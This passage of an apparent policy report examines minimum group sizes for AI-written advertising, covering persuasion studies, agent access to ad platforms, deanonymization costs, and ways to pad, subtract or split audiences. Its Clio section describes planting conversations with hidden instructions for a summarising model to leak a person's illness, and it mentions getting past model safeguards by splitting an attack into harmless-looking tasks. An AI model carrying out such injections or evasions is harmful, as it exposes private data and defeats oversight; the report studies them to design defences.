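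The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that an advertising system may combine what a person says in a conversation with data about their behaviour, and infer something they never mentioned and would not expect it to work out. The ICO expects companies to understand which inferences affect the choice of advertisement, even when an AI system makes that choice.

### How much of the writing AI already does

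Some advertising systems use AI to find one message that works well on everybody. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes one used at Meta. Models generate and refine many candidates, another model ranks them, and a live experiment gradually moves traffic away from the weak ones. The main test compared 50 advertisements, and the best one refined by AI got 45.1% more engagement than the best one written by a person. The live experiment was essential because the advertisement that the ranking model placed first finished 43rd. Every version in such a test needs many viewers, so this kind of AI writing is compatible with a minimum audience size for each message.

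Other systems choose a version for each viewer. *Interactor* (2026) describes a search advertising system that combines titles, descriptions and images. One advertisement can yield thousands of combinations, which the system scores for the individual viewer before picking one. It also writes some titles in real time, but only for its most valuable traffic. *NextAds* (2026) proposes generating a personalised video at the moment of display.

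A conversational agent composes every reply for one person. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told chat models to promote sponsored books. The models tailored their pitch to the user 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers included sponsored books without telling the models to persuade anyone. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's advertisements separate from the answers, so they do not work this way. But in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

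### Experiments on personalised persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people each debated a social or political question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. For each kind of debate, the table shows the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side afterwards, relative to the odds after debating a human who had no personal data.

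| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The first row shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat humans. Measuring what the data added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but that result came from a calculation error. In September 2026, the researchers published an *Author Correction* giving the difference as +48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07. The experiment therefore can't establish that personalisation helped, but with only 150 debates in each of the two groups, it could easily have missed a real effect.

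*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalisation had a small effect. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The study tested three kinds of personalisation: giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that included personal details, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point in any of the paper's studies.

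| Change to the persuasion | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 points |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 points |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 points |

These two studies are compatible. Salvi and colleagues' interval includes both a small and a large benefit. In their short debates, GPT-4 also wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had little chance to learn about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations averaged seven turns. Even without a profile, a model could answer the participant's objections, so a profile may have added little.

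Later experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that AI persuades mainly through the volume of what it writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did not test personal data, but found that AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate test with real money, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to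 1.9 points five to ten months later.

Personalisation has appeared more effective in advertising. Kapoor and Kumar (2025) ran a randomised test on WhatsApp with an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. It involved more than 21,000 consumers, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Personalised videos made with AI had a click rate 6 to 9 percentage points higher than either personalised images or a generic video. The comparison with the generic video suggests that personalisation helped, but the effect might fade as the novelty of personalised videos wears off.

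Getting someone to click is different from changing their opinion. An advertisement has to compete for attention, and a personal detail may be enough to make someone look. People in a persuasion experiment have already agreed to read the messages, so getting their attention matters less. That would explain why the effect was large on WhatsApp and small in political conversations.

The kind of tailoring also matters. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people rated products higher when AI-written advertisements matched the personality trait of openness (4.14 against 3.71), but matching for neuroticism made no significant difference. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on a study in which neither customised messages nor conversations with a chatbot moderated people's political views more than a single basic argument. *Annie,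 Are You Okay?* (2026) calls the evidence that personalisation adds to AI persuasion mixed, which seems right.

A rule that forced everyone to receive the same message would therefore probably remove little of AI's influence on mass political persuasion. The experiments are weaker evidence about the harm a minimum group size is meant to prevent, because they averaged effects over thousands of people, and none gave a model someone's debts or medical history and told it to exploit them. A message that lures one person to a fake login page may work because it mentions their real bank and a payment they made yesterday, whether or not personal details make arguments about school uniforms more convincing.

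### A minimum on the message

The direct remedy is to count the people who see each message as well as the people in the audience. If a platform required at least 1,000 viewers per message, the lender could send its 25,000 customers no more than 25 versions. The rule would also block some harmless messages, such as a Welsh translation for 300 customers.

Chrome applied a rule of this kind in Protected Audience, another part of Google's Privacy Sandbox. Unlike FLoC, Protected Audience let an advertiser's website add visitors to an "interest group", which the browser stored with advertisements to show on other sites (Philipse, *Post Third Party Cookies Analyzing Google's Protected Audience API*). When the user later visited a site with advertising space, the browser held an auction among the stored advertisements. *Evaluating Google's Protected Audience Protocol* (2024) describes the aim as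 targeting people by interest without letting advertisers or publishers link requests to an individual.

A visitor could still have received an advertisement made for them alone, so Chrome allowed an advertisement to win only if enough users could see it. Hamilton (2024) announced in *PSA* that Chrome would begin enforcing this on up to 20% of traffic, excluding browsers in a test of blocking third-party cookies.

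Google counted two advertisements as the same if they shared three web addresses: those of the interest group's owner, the script that placed the bid, and the advertisement itself. It planned to add the advertisement's size later. Each combination had to reach a threshold of k users within a set period, and Google periodically updated its status. Noise affected the threshold, so an advertiser could not be sure exactly how many users it needed. Chrome also counted browsers in which the advertisement would have won the auction, because an advertisement that could not yet be shown would otherwise never have reached the threshold.

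The main weakness was that Chrome counted advertisements by their address, not their text. Mozilla's analysis of the design lists several temporary measures, including one that let advertisements contact the network. An advertisement at a single address could therefore have loaded its text from a server after winning the auction. If the server recognised the browser, perhaps from a third-party cookie, it could have sent each person a different text while Chrome counted only one advertisement. The list also includes reports to advertisers about individual events, which a minimum audience for the advertisement would not make anonymous. Padding, which defeated Facebook's minimum audience size, can also defeat a minimum audience for each message.

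Google included Protected Audience in the October 2025 announcement that it would retire Topics, and gave the same reasons for both.

Any new version of the rule would have to apply the minimum to whole messages, because a minimum on each part is easy to satisfy. Thirty titles, thirty descriptions and thirty images make 27,000 combinations, enough to give each of the lender's 25,000 customers a different advertisement. If the lender used the parts about equally, more than 800 people would still see each title, and only the combination would single anyone out, as with the black suit and the dog.

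A strict count of identical messages has the opposite problem, because a model can word the same offer differently for everyone without using any personal data. A platform could instead count how many people share the facts it gives the model. If the lender's model received only a customer's gender, age band (one of six) and region (one of twelve), the 144 possible combinations would average 174 customers each. If it also received the customer's occupation (one of 100), the average would fall below two. Customers would not be spread evenly, so the platform would have to check every combination.

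Counting the facts given to a model works for advertisements, where the platform can fix those facts before the model writes, but not for conversations, where the user keeps supplying new ones. A platform can withhold a user's profile and past chats from an AI sales agent, but if the user mentions a divorce, the agent can use it in the next reply.

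## Whether AI agents make evasion cheaper

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Someone trying to evade a minimum group size may have to gather facts about the target, build a list or a set of attributes, operate an advertising account, plan a series of queries, and spread the work over many accounts. An agent can now research a person for a few dollars, and several platforms let agents run ad campaigns. Getting a new advertising account approved can still take days or weeks.

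The argument that agents make evasion cheaper relies on evidence about these separate tasks. None of that evidence comes from a test in which an agent tried to get around a minimum audience size.

### Gathering facts about a target

A sender who describes a target by attributes instead of uploading an email address must first learn those attributes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an early result by Robin Staab and colleagues that language models can infer someone's location, occupation and income from their online posts with high accuracy. Yuntao Du and colleagues later built AutoProfiler, a team of four agents that extract sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts, and reported 85% to 92% accuracy. But the researchers searched LinkedIn by hand to find out who the account holders were.

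Lermen and colleagues automated that search. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, account handles and links. An agent then used the summary to search the web for the person.

The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each search cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers estimate that a human investigator might need hours for the same work.

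These people were easier to find than most, since someone who links to LinkedIn probably isn't trying to hide. In two smaller tests on Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of them, and was right 72% to 90% of the time when it named someone. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It seems to have identified nine of the scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. Models have improved since the study appeared in February 2026, so an agent would probably do better now.

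A sender who already knows the target's name may want to find the accounts where that person writes more freely. Lermen and colleagues tested this by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Software compared summaries of the profiles and accounts and picked the 100 closest accounts for each person. One model chose the best match, and a stronger model checked it and rated its confidence. When the researchers set the required confidence high enough for 99% of the matches to be right, they found 45.1% of the people's accounts. An older method, which compared attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

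Everyone in that test had a matching account, which a real sender couldn't assume. In a separate test on Reddit, the researchers calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, the method would still find about 9% of those accounts, and 90% of its answers would be right.

People who write more are also easier to find. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

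Finding someone's posts helps an advertiser more on Facebook, where the advertiser has to know which interests Facebook has assigned to that person, than on LinkedIn, where members' skills are already public. Guessing those interests from posts is unreliable, and a single wrong guess removes the target from the audience. If AutoProfiler's accuracy applied to interests and its errors were independent, four guesses would all be right 52% to 72% of the time, but 18 guesses would all be right only 5% to 22% of the time. An advertiser could still try many sets of guesses, because the campaigns are cheap.

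### Building lists and choosing attributes

An agent saves little work on an uploaded list, since the sender can reuse the same padding for every target.

An AI agent could save a sender more work when there are many attributes to choose from. Rijo (2026) reports in *Advertisers gain 900 BCN audience segments bookable by AI prompt* that the segments draw on more than 80 million profiles from over 50 German web domains. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI buying agents gain AudienceMix data segments through an MCP server* that agents can also reach the catalogue of AudienceMix, another audience data supplier, but that human traders keep final approval.

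A sender would probably have to combine several such segments to single someone out. A platform can count the people who match the combination and refuse it if there are too few, no matter how quickly an agent found it.

### Operating an advertising account

Most platforms that allow agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Meta opened its advertising system to Claude and ChatGPT on 29 April 2026 and let them create and edit campaigns from the first day. Meta said setup "takes minutes, not days", as quoted in PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT*. On 16 July, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) announced that any developer with a Meta app could connect an agent.

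An AI agent can handle every step on Meta, from uploading the list to creating the advertisement. Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists a tool that creates a custom audience and another that adds people to it by uploading hashed personal data.

X launched its own server on 24 August with 23 tools. Ten of them could make changes, but none built audiences. By October, X offered 74 tools, and agents could build custom audiences, make lists of people to exclude, and estimate an audience's size before spending anything.

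OpenAI released a plugin for ChatGPT advertisers in the week of 31 August. It works inside ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can turn a website or a written brief into ready-to-launch advertisements. PPC Land reports that it previews changes and asks the advertiser to confirm them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads* says advertisers can also ask for reviews that only recommend changes. On Amazon, one prompt can replace three or more operations and produce a campaign that needs only review and approval.

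Other companies have been more cautious. Microsoft's *AI Max for Search and other product news for August 2026* (2026) describes its server as read-only, so an agent can run reports and audits but cannot change a campaign. Google and Snap also give agents read-only access, though Snap plans to add write access later.

| Platform | Can an agent change campaigns? | Can it build custom audiences? | Step before an advertisement runs |
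|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | The advertiser's AI software asks for confirmation |
| X | Yes | Yes, by October 2026 | Someone, or the agent, activates the paused campaign |
| OpenAI | Yes, through its own plugin | Not stated | The advertiser confirms a preview |
| Amazon | Yes | Not stated | The advertiser reviews and approves |
| Microsoft, Google and Snap | No | No | The advertiser works without the agent |

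Programmers could automate campaigns on some platforms long before the new tools appeared. Levitan and Patel note that connecting an agent to Meta's advertising system used to require writing and maintaining custom code. The tools therefore mainly reduce the skill and time a campaign takes. They don't give advertisers access to smaller audiences.

The confirmation steps protect advertisers from mistaken spending by their own agents, but they don't protect the person being targeted, because an advertiser who wants to reach one person will confirm the campaign. Meta also lets account holders and developers restrict an agent to reading data or require approval for its actions, but an advertiser trying to evade the minimum group size has no reason to choose those settings.

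Agents may not run much advertising yet. In September 2026, Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising technology company Adform, said that neither of the industry's two competing agent protocols was running at scale (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). But a sender who uses only Meta or X doesn't need either protocol.

### Planning queries

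Researchers had already automated most of the known query attacks with ordinary software. The phone number attack on Facebook followed fixed steps, and the tracker for a statistical database is a formula. An agent could save an attacker from writing the software, and might adjust the method when a platform changes how it rounds its figures.

Language models help an attacker more when an attack requires thousands of small judgments. In one of their Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues had proposed matches for about 5,000 users. To decide which to trust, they ran a tournament in which a model compared two matches at a time and chose the more plausible one. Each round paired matches with similar scores, so the pairings depended on earlier results. After 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, the researchers could identify a third of the users with 99% precision. A person spending one minute on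 each comparison would need more than 600 hours.

An agent on X or Meta can also look up the size of an audience, which differencing relies on. It can do this faster than a person can, but it sees the same figures.

### Opening and running many accounts

As Weis warned, an attacker can get around a per-account limit by using more accounts. Once those accounts exist, agents make them easier to run. Microsoft describes an agency that used its server to build a dashboard for auditing more than 120 accounts, and Levitan and Patel describe a way for developers to set permissions on many accounts at once.

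Opening the accounts is harder to automate. Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads Manager BETA is here* explains that a new advertiser has to pass an identity check and then wait for OpenAI to review the account. Reger (2026) reports in *How To Create Ad Campaigns & Track Performance In ChatGPT* that one marketing agency waited 12 days. An agent can fill in the forms, but it can't supply a new legal identity for each account or shorten the review. A sender could apply for several accounts at the same time, so the identity check probably limits their number more than the wait does.

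### The cost per target

A simple model brings these tasks together. If F is the cost of preparing the method once, N is the number of targets, L is the labour for each target, p is the chance of detection for each target, and P is the penalty if the platform detects the sender, then

cost per target = F/N + L + p × P

Suppose a platform requires at least 1,000 matched users on an uploaded list but does not check the final audience. The table compares a sender who works by hand with one who uses an agent, assuming labour costs $30 an hour. The $4 for the agent's research is the top of the range that Lermen and colleagues paid, and all the other figures are invented.

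| Assumption | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the tools and writing software, once | $1,800 (60 hours) | $60 (two hours) |
| Advertising account and padding accounts, once | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Research and campaign setup, per target | $120 (four hours) | $7 ($4 for the agent and six minutes of checking) |
| Expected penalty, per target | $20 (2% of $1,000) | $20 (2% of $1,000) |
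| **Cost per target with one target** | **$3,140** | **$1,287** |
| **Cost per target with 100 targets** | **$170** | **$40** |

For 100 targets, using an agent saves about $130 per target, of which $113 is labour. The expected penalty is a small part of the cost by hand but half of the cost with an agent, so doubling the platform's chance of detecting the sender would raise the cost per target by 12% by hand and by about 50% with an agent. Better detection therefore becomes more valuable as labour gets cheaper.

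Suppose the platform raises its minimum from 1,000 to 10,000, and the accounts cost ten times as much. With 100 targets, a sender using an agent would pay about $148 per target, still less than the $170 that a sender working by hand paid under the old minimum.

The model uses the same chance of detection for both senders, which may be wrong. An agent could vary each list to look more like a legitimate advertiser's, or it could work so quickly and regularly that the platform notices it. Either effect would matter more than a further fall in the price of the research.

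### Tedious rules and final counts

Some protections work only because getting past them is tedious. Cohen searched LinkedIn by hand for only some of the EdX students at risk. For 333 students, an employer could discover unfinished courses from a typical CV. If an agent could search at the price Lermen and colleagues paid, $1 to $4 per person, covering all 333 would cost between $333 and $1,332. Facebook's first minimum, which was only a suggestion, also relied on advertisers not bothering to get around it.

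A minimum that the platform checks on the final audience does not depend on senders giving up after a few attempts. If the platform delivers an advertisement only when at least 1,000 people can actually receive it, an agent could try thousands of lists and filters for almost nothing, but the platform would refuse every combination that left one person.

The cost model assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only a fraction s succeed, the cost of each success is the cost per attempt divided by s. At $40 per attempt, each success costs $400 if one in ten attempts succeeds, and $400,000 if one in 10,000 does. If the platform's count is correct, s is zero, so cheaper labour makes no difference.

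However, the count may be wrong, and agents could make it harder to get right. They might run fake accounts that log in, scroll and receive advertisements, and so pass as active users. If each account cost $1 a month to run, bringing a group with one real person up to a minimum of 1,000 would cost $999 a month, and up to a minimum of 25,000 would cost $24,999. A large minimum would deter someone with one target, but a sender with thousands of targets could spread the cost across them. The platform would have to detect the fake accounts to stop that sender.

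### Email and direct messages

A minimum audience size doesn't apply to email or direct messages, so someone who wants to deceive one person may use those instead of an advertisement. According to Lermen and colleagues, Heiding and colleagues built agents that compiled profiles of people from public information and used them to write personalized phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link. The profiles were comprehensive for 88% of targets, and people clicked the links about as often as links in emails written by human experts. As with re-identification, the agents' advantage over a skilled person is mainly that they cost less.

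Lermen and colleagues also cite an argument by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that language models change the economics of cyberattacks. Criminals once had to send everyone the same attack because tailoring it took too much work, but with language models they can tailor it to each victim.

An email also needs no advertising account and no padding. Under the cost model's assumptions, reaching one person would cost $27 by email, including the research, the checking and the expected penalty, and $1,287 by advertisement. A minimum group size for advertisements is therefore unlikely to prevent much phishing.

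A sender might still prefer an advertisement to an email, because email services filter out many unwanted messages and the sender may not be able to contact the target directly. An advertisement can also appear repeatedly for weeks without the target suspecting that anyone singled them out. A minimum group size is more useful against this kind of covert influence, because email is a poor substitute for it.

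Email is also a poor replacement when the sender wants to learn something about the target. Korolova's campaigns and the attacks on Facebook's audience estimates revealed facts that Facebook held, without needing a reply from the people concerned.

### Detection, verification and accountability

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how quickly anyone can collect user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. Language model providers could also monitor for attempts to identify people, or train their models to refuse such requests. The researchers doubt that this would work well, because their method consists of steps that look harmless on their own, such as summarising a profile or ranking search results. In earlier work on the same interviews with scientists, Li got past a model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

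They also warn that k-anonymity and differential privacy were not designed for this kind of attack, because both assume structured data. A publisher can count how many people in a table share an age and postcode, but has no similar way to count how many share the details someone mentions in years of posts.

Advertising platforms have an advantage over these websites, because an agent has to sign in before it can run a campaign. On X, an agent acts with a particular user's permission and can see only that user's advertising accounts. Snap accepts only agents on its own list, and an organisation has to approve each one separately, even if the same company makes several. These rules give a platform a record that could help it link suspicious activity across accounts. However, a sender could avoid the rules by having an agent operate the ordinary website.

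The ICO wants evidence that companies can trace what their agents do. It sent 30 questions to companies that build or use agents, including advertising companies, and asked for answers by 20 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the questions cover agent identifiers, separation between sessions, and logs that would show tampering.

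In its November 2026 study of agents in advertising, the ICO concludes that language models and agents do not create new data protection requirements, but can change how companies must apply existing ones. A company that lets an agent choose audiences or run a campaign remains responsible for the personal information involved. If it relies on a supplier's system, it needs more than a label or a promise in a contract as evidence of where the data comes from, what it is for and who controls it.

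The ICO also sees possible benefits in some new advertising systems that use fewer intermediaries, limit access to personal information or rely on less detailed signals. Whether these systems protect people depends on how companies design them.

Holding companies responsible raises the penalty in the cost model. That should matter to an established lender with a reputation and assets to lose, but it will matter less to a stalker using a false name. An identity check or a correct count of the final audience is more likely to stop the stalker.

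## Writing a minimum group size into rules for AI systems

AI companies already apply minimum group sizes when they study how people use their chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict how customers can use their models in political campaigns, but neither restriction sets a minimum group size.

### Padding a cluster in Clio

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, groups similar conversations and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Someone can pad a cluster just as an advertiser can pad a list. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to know which illness a particular person discussed with Claude. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the model that writes the summaries. If Clio groups them with the target's conversation,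 the cluster meets the minimum and its summary may name the illness. Otherwise, the planted conversations are one short of the minimum and Clio discards them.

The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical conversations and 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. With Claude models, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom named the right illness 39% of the time, compared with 22% for an attacker who couldn't see Clio's summaries. A more cautious attacker answered only when a summary clearly matched the target and named an illness. It answered for 17% of targets and was always right. Clio's last privacy layer, a model that checks summaries for private information, caught none of the 163 revealing summaries in a test across four families of models.

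The attack worked less often on larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) calls this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. Sampling is a strong defence because, if a study used one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design, and that malicious users reportedly already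 have very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

Anthropic let three outside groups run studies on about 250,000 conversations each, and asked a team at Imperial College London to try to re-identify users from the results. In two weeks, the team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers a higher minimum number of users the most effective remedy and plans to raise its minimums substantially. The audit didn't test planted conversations, because the team worked only from the published results.

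Anthropic also acknowledges that readers can sometimes recover a withheld count by subtracting the other counts from the total. It treats this as a privacy harm only if the recovered count reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

### Urania's guarantee and what it costs

Clio's protection depends on how well its models follow instructions to leave out private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative that uses differential privacy. The system adds noise when it forms clusters and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, so a planted conversation can influence the summary only through them.

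This protection makes the results less complete. The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total ε is the sum of the privacy losses from each step, including the choice of keywords.

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Urania's formal privacy guarantee is weak at the settings where Urania is most useful. Even at ε = 5, one conversation can make an output up to about 148 times as likely. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who discusses an illness with a chatbot ten times could have a total privacy loss of 50.

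Urania still did better than Clio against planted conversations. With Claude models, the cautious attacker was right every time against Clio, but 48% of the time against Urania at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers, so this comparison isn't independent of Urania's developers.

When a language model compared pairs of summaries, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately, so the result may not mean much. Google has since used Urania on real conversations to study what people ask Nano Banana, its image model, to create or edit (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

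### Usage policies

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "the generation or distribution of scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This is almost the reverse of a minimum group size, because it restricts messages sent at scale. Writing personalised appeals to 25,000 voters would presumably break the rule, but writing one for a single undecided voter might not. OpenAI's separate rules against election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting would cover some messages to individuals. Advertisements in ChatGPT must follow the same usage policies.

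An earlier version of OpenAI's policy prohibited campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". The Mozilla Foundation tested the policy with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and produced personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes.

Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content. After users complained that this interfered with policy research and civic education, Anthropic narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that "involve voter and campaign targeting". The policy covers personalised targeting based on individual profiles or data, so it applies however many voters a campaign profiles. Anthropic enforces its election rules with automated classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse.

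These rules apply only to politics. They wouldn't stop a lender from using a model to write a different advertisement for each customer.

### Political advertising without a higher minimum

*Google and Twitter Changed Their Rules on Political Ads. Why Won't Facebook?* (Abril, 2019) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Facebook might raise its minimum for political advertisers from 100 people to a couple of thousand. Other evidence suggests that its minimum for uploaded lists was still 20 in 2021. Quartz gave an example of what the higher minimum would prevent. In the 2016 Republican primary, Ted Cruz's campaign reportedly looked for 60 likely voters in Iowa who might be won over by a promise to legalise fireworks. The campaign could still have reached them on another platform, by post or by going door to door.

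Facebook decided against limiting targeting. Leathern (2020), in *Expanded Transparency and More Controls for Political Ads*, explained that campaigns and nonprofits had stressed how much they relied on it. Facebook would instead show the approximate size of each political ad's intended audience in its public archive, and let people opt out of ads aimed at uploaded lists. Leathern also wrote that more than 85% of US presidential candidates' spending on Facebook went to ad campaigns with audiences above 250,000. Spending is a poor measure of how often candidates targeted small groups, because reaching 60 people costs almost nothing, but the figure does suggest that a minimum audience of 2,000 would have affected only a small part of their budgets.

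According to Axios' *Google changes to political ad policy to limit targeting* (2019), Google stopped election advertisers from targeting people by party membership or support for particular candidates. Advertisers could still target people by age, gender and postcode, or place advertisements beside content on a chosen subject. Age, gender and postcode are all quasi-identifiers, so this rule alone would not stop an advertiser from describing a very small group. Grace Briscoe of the advertising company Centro told Abril that smaller campaigns might have to spend two or three times as much to reach people who could vote for them.

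The EU chose consent, limits on data and disclosure for its political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' summary of the agreed targeting rules, *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person gave explicit and separate consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity. Each advertisement must also disclose who paid for it and which audience it targets, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

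Meta responded by ending political, electoral and social issue advertising in the EU on 6 October 2025, citing "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" (*Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). Google left the market too, so the consent rule has hardly been tested on the largest platforms.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the withdrawal hurt Germany's centrist parties most. Before the 2025 federal election, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. These figures show which parties had relied on advertisements, but not whether losing them changed a later election's result. Dachwitz's *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026) found that campaigns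 in eastern Germany seemed more varied without the advertisements, but depended more on social media algorithms that reward populism.

Meta's ban has also let some prohibited advertisements through. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Meta rejects such advertisements when someone points them out. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes similar failures by social media platforms during Hungary's election in April 2026.

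### Testing a sample clause

Suppose a legislature passed this rule: "No AI system may select or address a group of fewer than 1,000 people." Taken literally, it would prohibit every chatbot reply, because a reply addresses one person. Suppose regulators therefore applied it only to advertising. A property developer who wanted to use an AI agent to pressure one town councillor before a planning vote would have at least five ways to do so without clearly breaking the rule.

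| Method | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Padding | Lists the councillor with 999 people who block advertisements |
| Subtraction | Includes a list of 5,000 residents and excludes 4,999 of them |
| Individual messages | Shows 1,000 residents different advertisements, one of which mentions the councillor's debts |
| Repeated use | Shows an advertisement once to each of ten groups of 1,000 that have only the councillor in common |
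| Multiple accounts | Runs those ten campaigns from ten accounts |

With repeated use, the councillor sees the advertisement ten times and 9,990 other people see it once. The developer has aimed most of the pressure at one person without hiding the message from anyone else.

### Rewriting the clause

The first change is to count only people who can receive the message. The legislature could define them as real users to whom the platform has shown an advertisement in the past 30 days. This would exclude people with ad blockers, though not fake accounts that behave like active users.

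The rule should apply to the final audience. The platform would count the people left after all filters and exclusions, and count again whenever the advertiser changes the audience. It would then refuse the developer's campaign, because the subtraction leaves one person.

The rule also has to apply the minimum to each message, and treat advertisements as the same message if an AI system wrote them from the same facts about the recipient. An advertisement based on the councillor's debts would then need an audience of 1,000 people with the same debts.

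A time window deals with repeated use. For each person eligible for an advertisement, at least 999 others would have to be eligible at least as often over any 30 days. The platform would therefore have to remove the councillor from the developer's other nine campaigns after the first.

Finally, someone has to be responsible. "No AI system may" doesn't identify anyone whom a regulator can fine. The revised rule makes the platform responsible for counting, and the advertiser for splitting a campaign between accounts:

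> A platform may deliver an advertisement only if at least 1,000 people can still receive it after all filters and exclusions. Advertisements count as the same if they are identical, or if an AI system wrote them from the same facts about each recipient. Over any 30 days, at least 999 other people must be eligible for an advertisement as often as any one recipient is. The platform must treat accounts under common control as one advertiser. An advertiser who divides a campaign to avoid these limits is liable for doing so.

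The developer could still get around this version by writing ten different advertisements by hand, all making the same argument, and showing one to each group. To catch this, the platform would have to judge whether two advertisements have the same purpose, which is harder than counting. The developer could also ask ten allies to run the campaigns, and the platform might never discover the connection.

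The revised clause covers only reach, so the platform's reports to advertisers need a separate limit, such as a privacy budget shared by all accounts under common control.

### Small groups with good reasons

The bookshop whose list matched 900 active customers could not advertise to them under this rule, even if it showed them all the same advertisement. The rule would favour large companies, as Google's old minimum of 1,000 did, because a chain with 50 shops could still advertise to its own customers.

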